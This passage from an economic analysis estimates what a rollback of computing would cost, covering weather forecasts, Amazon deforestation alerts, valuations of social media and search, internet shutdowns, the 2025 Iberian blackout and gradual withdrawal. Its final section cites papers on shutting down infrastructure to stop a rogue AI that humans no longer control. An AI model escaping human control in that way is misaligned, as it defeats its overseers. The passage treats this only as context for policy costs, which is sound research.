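Here m is the new typical error divided by the present one. Between 2005 and 2017 the error fell from 1.37°C to 1.08°C, or about 2% a year. Forty years at that rate would change it by a factor of 2.2, so doubling the error fairly approximates 1980s forecasting. If people had no forecasts and only knew the seasonal average, the error would be four times as large.

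| Typical error | Extra deaths a year | Value at $10 million each | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the present level | 9,000 | $90 billion | 0.3% |
| Four times the present level | 45,000 | $450 billion | 1.5% |

The statistical uncertainty in the first row is wide, from about 4,000 to 14,000 deaths. The second row is probably too high, because it extrapolates from forecast errors of about a degree to much larger ones. People can also see current conditions for themselves, and they would learn to rely less on poor forecasts. Shrader and colleagues found that people in places with less accurate forecasts already respond to them less.

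People who act on a forecast often give something up, such as an outing or a day's work. After subtracting the value of what they give up, Shrader and colleagues put the value of halving the error at $2.1 billion a year, a tenth of the value of the lives saved. The loss in the first row would then be closer to 0.03% of GDP. This lower estimate depends on people weighing the risks correctly, which is doubtful because the danger of a warm day is hard to judge, so the actual loss is probably between 0.03% and the figure in that row.

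Hurricane forecasts are worth less per year to the United States than these daily ones. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied all 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland between 2005 and 2022. They compared counties that had the same winds but different forecasts. Where the forecast wind speed was 8–10 metres a second too low, damage was over $220 million higher per county. One reason is that federal money for protection depends on the forecast. Counties expecting winds above 30 metres a second received $36 million more than those expecting light winds.

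Errors in forecasts of hurricane wind speed fell by 0.4% a year before 2007, when Congress began to fund a programme to improve the forecasts, and by 3% a year afterwards. According to a paper revised in February 2026, the gains since 2007 cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per storm. With 31 storms in 18 years, losing those gains would cost $3.4 billion a year, about 0.01% of GDP. Wind-speed forecasts had barely improved before 2007, so losing those earlier gains as well would add little to this cost. But going back to 1980s forecasting would also make predictions of a storm's path much worse.

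Poor countries have more lives at stake. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, counted an average of 170 deaths a day from weather, climate and water disasters in the 1970s and 1980s, and 40 a day in the 2010s, a difference of about 47,000 deaths a year. WMO attributes much of the decline to early warnings, but the 1970 cyclone in Bangladesh and the 1983 drought in Ethiopia account for about half of the deaths in the first two decades. Countries have also become richer and built shelters. WMO and the UN's disaster agency report that death rates from disasters are nearly six times as high in countries with poor warning systems, but differences in wealth distort that comparison too.

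People can evacuate a coast with two or three days' notice, and volunteers with radios and megaphones can spread the word. A rollback that left satellites, a modest forecasting model and radio in place would therefore still save most of the lives that storm warnings save now. Losing the satellites would be far more dangerous, because a cyclone could approach across the open ocean almost unseen.

### Watching forests and air

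Satellites also help governments enforce environmental law. In 2004 Brazil introduced DETER, a system that compares satellite images of the Amazon over time and alerts the environmental police to new clearings. The alerts must come quickly because officers can seize or destroy a tractor only if they reach the site before it is moved.

*DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) used cloud cover to measure the effect of enforcement on deforestation. DETER, Brazil's satellite alert system, cannot detect clearing through clouds, so a district gets fewer alerts and fewer officers in a cloudy year, for reasons that have little to do with how much forest people are clearing. The study covered 521 districts from 2006 to 2016, used fines as a sign of police presence, and controlled for rainfall and temperature. It found that increasing enforcement by half reduced deforestation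 in the average district by about 25% the following year.

Between 2007 and 2016 people cleared 69,500 km² of the Amazon. Assunção and colleagues estimate that without DETER, and with enforcement at its earlier level, they would have cleared 279,000 km². That is about 28,000 km² a year, roughly the rate in 2004, the worst year of the 2000s, so the estimate is plausible. But it is very imprecise, because the 95% interval for the effect it is based on runs from almost zero to twice the central estimate.

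The forest DETER saved held 7.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 0.77 billion for each year, based on the economists' figure of 36,700 tonnes per square kilometre. That is worth $7.7 billion a year at $10 a tonne, a low price for carbon, and $146 billion a year at $190 a tonne, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the damage a tonne does.

A slower system could keep some of this benefit. Until 2011 DETER sent alerts only every two weeks, and analysts could compare printed satellite photographs by eye at about that pace. They would still need a satellite and a ground station to receive its pictures.

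Automation made pollution data in China more accurate. Before it, city officials whose careers depended on clean air helped report pollution levels. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after cities switched to automatic monitors. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35% immediately and stayed there. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, so the false figures had probably kept people from protecting themselves. An earlier version of the paper found more under-reporting in poorer cities.

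If China went back to the old system and officials under-reported as they did before, reported pollution would fall by about 26% (1 − 1/1.35) with no change in the air. Inspectors from another city could prevent this without computers by collecting filters and weighing them in a laboratory. Automation doesn't fully prevent under-reporting either. Slides from a 2026 ABFER meeting of economists discuss evidence that local governments later found ways to under-report through their contracts with the companies that run the monitors.

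### Energy, water and waste

Computing also harms the environment, and a rollback would reduce that harm. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world total, and projects 945 by 2030. Steady growth between those figures would put 2026 use at about 550. The agency attributes 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to data centres' electricity in 2024. At the same emissions per terawatt-hour, the 2026 total would be about 240 million tonnes. At $190 of damage per tonne, that would be $45 billion a year, or 0.04% of world GDP.

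On the central estimate, Brazil's deforestation alerts alone prevented about three times those emissions each year. Published estimates for the whole computing sector, including phones, home computers and networks, range from about 1.5% to 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. At the top of that range, the damage would be roughly 0.4% of world GDP, which is enough to matter in the comparison. Giving up computers would save only part of this, because people would drive to meetings they now hold online and lorries would take longer routes.

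This account should include only damage that nobody pays for, such as carbon emissions. Avoiding the electricity bill is not a further benefit, because users already pay it through the price of computing services, and the losses in earlier sections are mostly net of that price.

Closing data centres would save little water nationally, but the saving would be important in some places. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, roughly as much as 600,000 Americans use at home. The power stations that supply them consumed about twelve times as much. In a dry county with several large data centres, closing them could noticeably reduce the strain on the water supply.

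Level 1 would not reduce this present use, but it would slow the growth, since AI accounts for much of the projected increase. Level 2 would also save the electricity that AI chips use now. According to the UN's *Global E-waste Monitor 2024*, people threw away 62 million tonnes of electrical goods in 2022, of which screens and small computing and telephone equipment made up about 10 million. A level 3 or 4 rollback would eventually reduce this waste, but first it would add millions of working machines to it. Less than a quarter of the world's electronic waste is documented as recycled.

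## Social media and other free online services

Search engines, email, online maps and social media are free to use, as weather forecasts are, so GDP shows very little of what they are worth to their users. Most people say they would want a lot of money to give these services up. Social media may be an exception, because experiments suggest that many of its users would be glad to lose it if everyone else lost it too.

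### What people would accept to give them up

GDP can fall when people switch to a better, free service, for example when a family stops buying encyclopedias and reads Wikipedia instead. The information sector made up 4–5% of GDP in 2016, the same share as 35 years earlier, according to *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019).

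To measure the missing value, the economists offered American Facebook users money to stop using it for a month. Each person could accept or refuse a single offer of between $1 and $1,000. To give people a reason to answer honestly, the economists carried out the choice of one person in every 200, and checked that those who took the money stayed off Facebook. The median value, meaning the offer that half of the users would refuse, was $48 a month in 2016 (95% interval $32 to $72) and $38 in 2017 ($27 to $52).

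The researchers also asked people about losing whole categories of service for a year, such as all search engines, but these questions were hypothetical. In a separate exercise, people picked the best and worst items from lists that mixed lost services with pay cuts. Their choices show roughly how large a pay cut was equivalent to each loss.

| Service lost for a year | Median compensation people asked for, 2017 | Equivalent pay cut in the ranking exercise |
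|---|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 | $500–1,000 |
| Email | $8,414 | $500–1,000 |
| Online maps | $3,648 | $10–100 |
| Video | $1,173 | $10–100 |
| Online shopping | $842 | $100–500 |
| Social media | $322 | $10–100 (Facebook only) |
| Music | $168 | $10–100 |
| Messaging | $155 | Under $1 (WhatsApp only) |

A later study, *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries and offered them between $5 and $100 to leave for a month. The median value of a month's access was $31, ranging from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. The study used rankings to value nine other services relative to Facebook, and estimated that the ten together were worth $2.5 trillion a year, about 6% of the countries' combined GDP. Facebook accounted for about a tenth of that. Users in poorer districts valued Facebook about as highly in dollars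 as users in richer ones, so losing it would be equivalent to losing a larger share of their income. Four of the eight economists worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and a fifth had done so during the research.

### Why the answers are so high

Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), a post on an economics blog, calls the figure for search hard to believe. The eight medians add up to about $32,000 a year, roughly the median American's entire income in 2017. Someone with that income could not pay that much for the services, but could still ask for it in return for giving them up, because income doesn't limit what people can ask for.

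People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found a very large gap between the two amounts for social media in *Valuing Facebook* (2019), though some people may have given low answers in protest at being asked to pay for something that had always been free. The ranking exercise, which comes closer to measuring what people would pay, puts the loss of all search engines at less than a $1,000 pay cut, or less than a seventeenth of the $17,530 in the table.

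A calculation like Fogel's for the railways gives a similar answer. In *A Day Without a Search Engine*, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2014) had people answer questions either online or in a university library. A typical question took 7 minutes online and 22 minutes in the library. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, estimated from this that search saves the average person 3.75 minutes a day. At $22 an hour, that is worth about $500 a year.

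Such answers can also misstate the cost of a rollback, because they describe one person losing a service that everyone else keeps. They can overstate the loss. Someone who gave up email alone might lose their job, but if every office lost email, the job would change and people would go back to memos and telephone calls. They can also understate it, since a person without a search engine could ask a colleague to look something up only if the colleague still had one.

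Adding up the values of separate services creates another error, because services can replace one another. If two map apps were equally good, people would need no payment to give up either one but would want a large payment to give up both. For social apps, the value of an alternative also depends on who else moves to it. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more when a ban removed everyone from TikTok than when they were the only ones to leave. A rollback that closed all the apps would leave no alternative.

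One item in the ranking exercise avoids this problem because it covered the loss of the whole internet for a year. People ranked that loss between pay cuts of $1,000 and $5,000. For the roughly 225 million American adults online in 2017, the total is between $225 billion and $1.1 trillion, or 1–6% of GDP. The 13-country estimate is at the top of this range. Both estimates include online maps, so adding either one to the value of satellite navigation for drivers would count some of that value twice.

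### Paying people to leave Facebook

A high asking price shows that people want to keep a service, but not that the service makes their lives better. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues tested whether Facebook does in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by paying people to deactivate it for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They recruited 2,743 users through Facebook advertisements and asked how much each would want to be paid to deactivate. From the 61% who wanted less than $102, about 1,700 people, they randomly chose whom to pay.

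People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook over a fifth less than the control group and wanted less money to leave it again, which suggests that the amounts they first asked for partly reflected habit.

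Allcott, Gentzkow and many co-authors ran a much larger experiment with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. The treatment group left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the control group left for only the first week. They reported the political results in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024) and the emotional results in a 2025 paper.

| Outcome | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 |
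|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,700 | 19,857 |
| Well-being or emotional state | 0.09 SD better | 0.06 SD better |
| News knowledge | 0.19 SD lower | No significant change in the overall index |
| Polarisation | 0.16 SD lower, mainly on political issues | Close to zero |

The 2020 experiment also included 15,585 Instagram users. Their emotional state improved by 0.04 standard deviations, and their polarisation hardly changed. Further analysis suggested that the improvements came from people over 35 on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram. People who left Facebook knew less about general news, but may have believed fewer false stories.

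The larger study provides better evidence on polarisation, so there is little reason to expect that closing Facebook for a few weeks would reduce it. Both studies found a small gain in well-being. But neither shows what would happen if everyone left, because the participants' friends stayed on the platforms.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

A student who leaves Instagram while her friends stay may miss invitations and jokes. If they all left, they would have to share these some other way. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this difference among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would want in return for deactivating their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked whether users would want money, or would pay, to have the accounts of all participating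 students at their university deactivated.

The sample included 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users, and some students who used neither app. The table shows how much each change was worth to students on average, with losses as negative numbers.

| Change for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user leaves alone | −$55 | −$47 |
| A user leaves when other students have also had an offer to leave | −$39 | −$37 |
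| All participants leave, value to a user | +$24 | +$6 |
| All participants leave, value to a non-user | +$65 | +$39 |

If a world without TikTok counts as zero, life with TikTok is worth −$24 to the average user, who would pay $24 for everyone to leave. Leaving alone would make the user another $55 worse off, so being the only one without TikTok is worth −$79. The user therefore keeps the app, despite preferring that nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. For Instagram, life with the app is worth −$6, and being the only one without it is worth −$53.

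The usual method would show a loss from a rollback that would actually be a gain. Suppose 660 of a university's 1,000 students use TikTok, the same share as among those who began the survey. The usual method adds up what each user would want to be paid to quit while the others stayed, which gives a loss of 660 × $55, or about $36,000, over four weeks. If everyone quit together, users would gain 660 × $24 and non-users 340 × $65, a total of about $38,000.

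Students could not easily get this gain by agreeing among themselves to leave. Even when other students also had an offer to leave, TikTok users still wanted $39 to do so, so anyone who promised to leave would be tempted to come back. A rule that applied to everyone would remove that temptation. Not every free service is like TikTok. When the economists repeated the experiment with map apps, students placed a positive value on everyone having them, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

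The result is less certain for Instagram than for TikTok. The median TikTok user would pay $10 for everyone to leave, but the median Instagram user would want $10 to accept it, so Instagram's average gain depends on a minority with strong feelings. Many users also refused to take part, and they probably liked the apps more than those who agreed. Only 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, so the overall gain would disappear if the other 54% valued the app's existence at just over $5 on average. For TikTok, where 57% agreed, that average would have to be about $32.

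The economists never carried out a mass deactivation, because they did not recruit enough students at any university. A four-week break also differs from a permanent ban. 60% of TikTok users would pay for the break, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues themselves doubt that a ban for adults makes sense, since many users benefit and older people may feel less pressure to join. They would rather regulate features that make life worse for non-users, such as hiding comments from people without an account.

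Facebook's early spread gives some evidence for the trap. The site opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses these dates to measure its effect on students. An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. Because a whole college gained access at once, this estimate includes the effect of other students' use. The increase is still small, and Facebook at that time had far less video and no personalised ranking of posts.

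### Teenagers and age limits

Much of the case for restricting social media concerns teenagers. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

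In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones changed childhood even for children who rarely used them, because their friends were online. Comparing heavy and light users of the same age would miss this effect. The experiments with college students make his argument plausible, but they do not show how large the effect is on younger teenagers.

Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes one of the first evaluations, which followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the rule began until three months after. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Daily use stayed the same among those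 aged 12 and 13 and fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15.

About two-thirds of the adolescents had encountered an age check, usually a request to state their age or submit a photograph. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and 9% to 29% reported using someone else's. In July, Holt (2026) reported no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots either, in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*. The government has defended the rule by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026).

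A rule that most teenagers evade may be worse for those who obey it than no rule at all. If the harm of being left out is proportional to the share of others who stay, the American figures imply that a TikTok user who leaves is no worse off once about 70% of the others leave too (55/79), and an Instagram user once about 89% do (47/53). In Australia, at most 15% of those under 16 had left after three months. These thresholds are rough, because Australian teenagers may differ from American students, but the rule was clearly far from getting teenagers to leave together.

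A false date of birth can help a teenager get past an age check, but not use a service whose servers have been switched off. The evasion of Australia's age limit therefore does not show that a rollback would fail in the same way. Australia's experience so far provides more evidence about enforcing an age limit than about life without social media.

### Family, business and politics

Messaging apps should be considered separately from public feeds, although the same companies often own both. In a laboratory experiment with European students, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers found that the median participant wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, compared with €97 for Facebook and €7 for Instagram. Participants said they used WhatsApp to organise their lives with family, friends and colleagues. For someone whose parents live in another country, the app may be the main form of contact.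 Telephone calls could replace some of this contact, but letters would be a poor substitute for video calls.

Small businesses would lose a cheap way to find customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that each dollar spent on Meta's advertising brings advertisers more than three dollars in revenue. Some of that revenue would otherwise have gone to competitors, and much of it covers the cost of making the goods. If every business lost online advertising at once, many customers would still buy similar things, probably from larger or more local shops. Firms that sell something unusual to buyers scattered across a country would lose the most.

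People with unusual needs are in a similar position. A town of 50,000 people probably has no one with a disease that affects one person in 100,000, but a social network with a billion users has about 10,000 such people. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on social media and young people is mostly a warning, but it accepts that online support can be important to members of racial and sexual minorities. A gay teenager in a small town may have nobody nearby to replace that support, so the average well-being of teenagers is a poor guide to what that person would lose.

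Social media also helps people to organise politically. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studied the Russian protests of 2011, using the early spread of the social network VK to separate its effect from other differences between cities. A 10% rise in VK's use increased the number of protesters by 19%. VK also increased support for the government, so it did more to help people coordinate than to increase opposition. In the 2020 American experiment, leaving Facebook or Instagram reduced political activity, mainly online, and had almost no effect on whether people voted.

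### When governments cut the internet

Government internet shutdowns show some of the social as well as economic harm that a sudden level 4 rollback could do. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, ranging from blocking one app during an exam to cutting off a whole region for months.

In August 2019 India cut telephone and internet connections in Kashmir. Families could not find out whether relatives were safe, and people had trouble calling ambulances. Fast mobile internet did not return until February 2021. In November 2019 Iran shut down almost all internet access during protests. Amnesty International later documented at least 304 deaths in the crackdown and argued that the shutdown had helped hide the killings from the world.

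*Pulling the Plug* (Gohdes, 2015) found that Syrian government forces killed significantly more people when the network was down. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) found that violent protests in India increased after shutdowns. Governments tend to cut the internet when they already expect trouble, so these comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of the shutdown from that of the crisis that prompted it.

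Security forces keep their own communications during an internet shutdown, whereas a rollback might also take away the state's computers, which would weaken surveillance as well as protest. But governments would probably exempt their armies and police first. Citizens would then lose their means of organising and of publishing evidence of abuse, while the state could still coordinate and watch them. Independent radio and newspapers could replace some of what citizens had lost, if the government allowed them.

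### Which services people would miss

Search would probably be the largest loss among the free services, because a useful search engine needs an index of billions of pages and many computers to search it. Libraries could answer some questions, but would take three times as long, and people would never ask many others. Losing email and messaging would also be a clear loss. Maps are easier to keep, since a simple satellite receiver can store a map of a whole country and works without a network.

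Plain text messages would be easy to exempt from a level 4 rollback. A modem of the 1980s sent 2,400 bits a second, so a two-kilobyte email would take about seven seconds. The MIRI draft's threshold for treating separate chips as one cluster is 25 gigabits a second, about ten million times faster. A government could therefore let people keep email and text messaging over slow lines with little risk of distributed training. Video calls would need faster links and closer supervision.

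Public social media feeds may be the service people would miss least. It seems more likely that American students would gain than lose if they all left TikTok. For Instagram, the average effect could be positive or negative, and for older adults it is unknown. These estimates leave out the political harm and the losses of isolated minorities, so they support not exempting feeds from a rollback more than they support a rollback for its own sake.

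Level 2 would affect feeds before email or maps, because companies use AI chips to choose what each user sees. Without those chips, platforms might go back to showing posts in chronological order. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tried this with Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms, and their polarisation did not change significantly.

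The main free service people would lose at level 2 is the AI chatbot. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, estimated that the average American user would want $98 to give up generative AI for a month. With 82 million users, that comes to $97 billion a year, about 0.3% of GDP in 2024. Many more people use chatbots now, so the present figure is probably higher, although, like other asking prices, it is biased upward.

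## What happens when many systems stop at once

The sector estimates so far assume that everything outside the sector still works. When a hospital loses its records, doctors can telephone the laboratory, and when a port goes back to paper, it can still pay its drivers by bank transfer. A level 4 rollback could take away the records, the telephones and the bank transfers together. For any two systems A and B,

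loss of both = loss of A + loss of B + interaction

The interaction is negative when people need both systems for the same job. A shop already closed by a power cut loses nothing more when the card network fails. The interaction is positive when each system is the backup for the other. If a family can call an ambulance by landline or mobile, losing one of them does little harm, but someone could die if both fail.

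Hospitals, ports and forecasters all rely on electricity, telecommunications, payments and a supply of chips, and many of their fallbacks do too. In the first days of a sudden stop, when people are looking for a fallback, the interactions that increase the total harm probably matter more than those that reduce it.

### How the Iberian blackout spread

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the European grid operators' summary of the official investigation, describes it as the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years. Rising voltage caused generators in Spain to disconnect, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more of them. Grid operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they switched it by hand. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*,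 that was far too slow for a collapse of about 90 seconds, and the investigators want the switching automated. Engineers in the 1950s ran grids with telephones and analogue controls, so a grid without networked computers is possible, but they had no solar farms and far fewer generators to coordinate.

The telephones failed next. Mobile base stations in Portugal have batteries that last between two and eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Home internet connections had stopped immediately, so people turned to their mobile phones just as the operators were shutting down 5G to save power. According to phone signal data in *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025), the share of Portuguese users with no service rose from under 0.1% to over 10% within two hours, and to more than a third that evening. The share peaked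 at 16% on the network with the most backup power and at over 90% on the newest network, where most customers had no service for more than a day.

Losing the telephones made it harder to help people endangered by the power cut. *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) collected reports from the country's ambulance services, none of which had a plan for a blackout. Traffic lights were out, most petrol stations could not pump fuel, and some emergency calls did not connect. Many hospitals kept their records and diagnostic machines running on generators but struggled to reach off-duty staff. Patients who depended on oxygen machines or ventilators at home had to find a hospital with power, and at least one died when a ventilator stopped.

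People could not use some of the existing fallbacks. Some ambulance services still had old VHF radios, but their crews were often unfamiliar with them. Landlines used to be more dependable in a power cut, but telephone companies are replacing the copper wires with optical fibre. In Portugal, emergency calls from fixed lines were severely restricted but still worked from mobile phones wherever at least one network was up (Lusa, *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts*, 2025), so losing the last network did much more harm than losing the first.

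### What the blackout cost

Carta and Moreno Azofra (2025), economists at the Spanish bank BBVA, report in *28A* that digital payments fell by 44% in the affected areas and cash withdrawals by 25%. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* estimates that Spanish households spent 34% less than usual that day. They made up over half of this in the next two days, reducing the net loss to 15% of a day's spending. Household spending is about 55% of Spanish GDP, so the blackout cost roughly 8% of one day's GDP, or less than €400 million.

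That estimate optimistically assumes that exports, investment and public services lost nothing. The employers' association CEOE put the cost at €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual GDP. It also warned that oil refineries could take a week or more to resume full operation and said that some industrial ovens had been damaged, according to Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). The government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025). CEOE and the government both published their figures within two days. Spain's tax agency later found that companies had recovered some of their lost sales the next day. Agencia Tributaria's *The April 28 blackout in daily sales* warns against such quick estimates because sales data take weeks to settle.

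In a rollback, the tills would still be off the next day, so spending would not recover as it did here. Without that recovery, the 34% fall in household spending, which makes up 55% of GDP, would alone have cost 19% of a day's GDP, even though the power had been on all morning. If a third of a normal day's spending takes place before 12:33, a full day without power would have cost nearly 30%.

Deaths also rose in Spain. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths with the number expected from earlier years, the temperature and the season. In Spain, 167 more people than expected died on the day of the blackout and the next two days (95% interval 28 to 300), an increase of 2.4%. More than half of the excess was among women aged 85 and over. Portugal had no clear increase. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance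 during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier Spanish estimate of 147 excess deaths, but its interval included zero.

At $10 million per life, 167 deaths would amount to a loss of $1.7 billion, about four times CaixaBank's estimate of the lost output. That figure is probably too high, because Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths over the whole week (72, with an interval from −202 to 319). Some of those who died may have been frail enough that they would have died within days anyway.

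### When the repair depends on the broken system

A 2022 outage at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, lasted longer because the engineers needed the network they were trying to fix. On 8 July, staff deleted a filter while upgrading the network, and the resulting flood of routing data crashed the central routers within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, internet and landline service for up to 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the Canadian regulator. Emergency calls and electronic payments also failed, and the Internet Society's *Rogers Outage* (2022) lists the border service among the organisations affected.

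Engineers could not reach the routers remotely, because remote access ran over the same network. They also had trouble contacting one another, since they used Rogers phones. The company had to send technicians to the sites, along with SIM cards from its competitors, and took about 14 hours to find the cause. In a general stop, the competitors' networks would be down too, so their SIM cards would not help. A government that wanted to restore part of its computing after a rollback would need a separate way for engineers to communicate.

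BNN Bloomberg (2022) reports an analyst's estimate that the Rogers outage cost the Canadian economy $142 million. A tool from the monitoring group NetBlocks estimates that shutting down Canada's whole internet would cost about $718 million a day, roughly a tenth of daily GDP. The Logic quotes the group's director, who took a quarter of that sum to estimate that losing Rogers for a day cost at least $180 million. The two estimates are not independent, because the analyst also used NetBlocks data. Taking a quarter also assumes that losing the last quarter of a country's internet costs no more than losing the first. Rogers customers could borrow a neighbour's phone or pay at a shop on another network, so losing everything would probably cost well over four times as much as losing Rogers.

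### Sudden or gradual withdrawal

A planned withdrawal over ten or twenty years would let people build each fallback before they needed it. It would also divide one large shock into smaller ones. Firms give up the least valuable uses of computing first, so the temporary loss while they adapt grows faster than the size of the cut. If it grows with the square of the cut, a common approximation for moderate shocks, and a government removes computing in n equal steps, then

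total temporary loss = n × (1/n)² = 1/n of the loss from a sudden stop

Withdrawing the technology in ten yearly steps would reduce the temporary loss to a tenth, and twenty steps would reduce it to a twentieth, so a ten-year withdrawal would achieve most of the possible reduction. The real reduction would be smaller, because people would not adapt fully within a year and some systems cannot be removed a tenth at a time. For example, a bank with computers in only half of its branches would have to keep two sets of accounts. A slower withdrawal would not reduce the loss that remains after people have adapted.

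Much of the work would be retraining. Office and clerical workers made up about 16% of American employment in 1983 and make up about 12% now. Restoring the old share in a workforce of 160 million would take 6.4 million more clerks. At $60,000 each, they would cost $384 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP. A ten-year plan would train 640,000 a year and a twenty-year plan 320,000, but a sudden stop would require all of them at once. Even 6.4 million may be too few, because offices in 1983 already had some computers, and banks, insurers and tax offices now handle far more transactions.

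Someone has to teach workers the methods used before computers. A clerk, navigator or laboratory technician who was 25 in 1985 is 66 now. A government that planned a twenty-year withdrawal would have to employ these people as teachers in the first few years, or reconstruct their methods from manuals. Paper forms, filing cabinets and spare stock are easier to provide. Slower paperwork would require ten extra days of goods, which would cost only 0.2% of GDP a year if firms built them up over a decade.

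Chips could become harder to get as the withdrawal went on. Exempted scanners, pacemakers and laboratory machines would still need replacement parts, but chip factories have enormous fixed costs and need very large sales to cover them. With fewer customers, they would have to charge more or close. A shortage of cheap parts can halt production of expensive goods. In 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because they lacked chips, many of which were simple, older designs. A government would need to stockpile parts for exempted equipment or pay some factories to stay open.

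### Who would lose most

Poor countries would lose less money than rich ones but could suffer more, because many never had the older systems that rich countries would go back to. Kenya had fewer than two landlines for every hundred people when mobile phones arrived. It now has about 1,500 bank branches and more than 300,000 mobile-money agents, shopkeepers who exchange cash for a balance on a customer's phone. Britain could try to reopen bank branches and telephone exchanges, but Kenya would have to build most of them.

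The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri measured part of what Kenyans would lose without mobile money. In a 2014 study, they found that when households suffered a setback such as illness or a failed harvest, those without mobile money cut their consumption by 7%, while those with it did not have to cut back, mainly because relatives could send them money. In 2016, Suri and Jack estimated that mobile money had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, 2% of the total, out of poverty. Ending the service would probably push some of them back, and ending it suddenly would also leave them unable to use the balances on their phones.

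Countries that sell digital services abroad would lose export income. Software and outsourcing make up about 7% of India's GDP, and most of the customers are overseas. Families that depend on money from relatives abroad would have to wait for it to arrive by post or through a bank.

The Spanish deaths suggest that the people at greatest risk in rich countries would be the very old and those who rely on medical equipment at home. People with savings, cash at home and neighbours they know would manage better than those who live alone and need each electronic payment to get by.

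### Published estimates for an emergency shutdown

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, covers ways to stop an AI system that humans no longer control. Vermeer expects "massive economic harm" from shutting down the internet without preparation, because finance, traffic control, public safety and the control systems of power stations and factories all depend on it. Detonating nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics would be worse, because the pulse could also wreck power lines and transformers. Vermeer does not put a price on either.

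Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe, and that cutting off power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. This paper does not estimate the cost of the damage either. Gruetzemacher recommends securing supplies of food, medicine and power beforehand, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they believe people will survive it.

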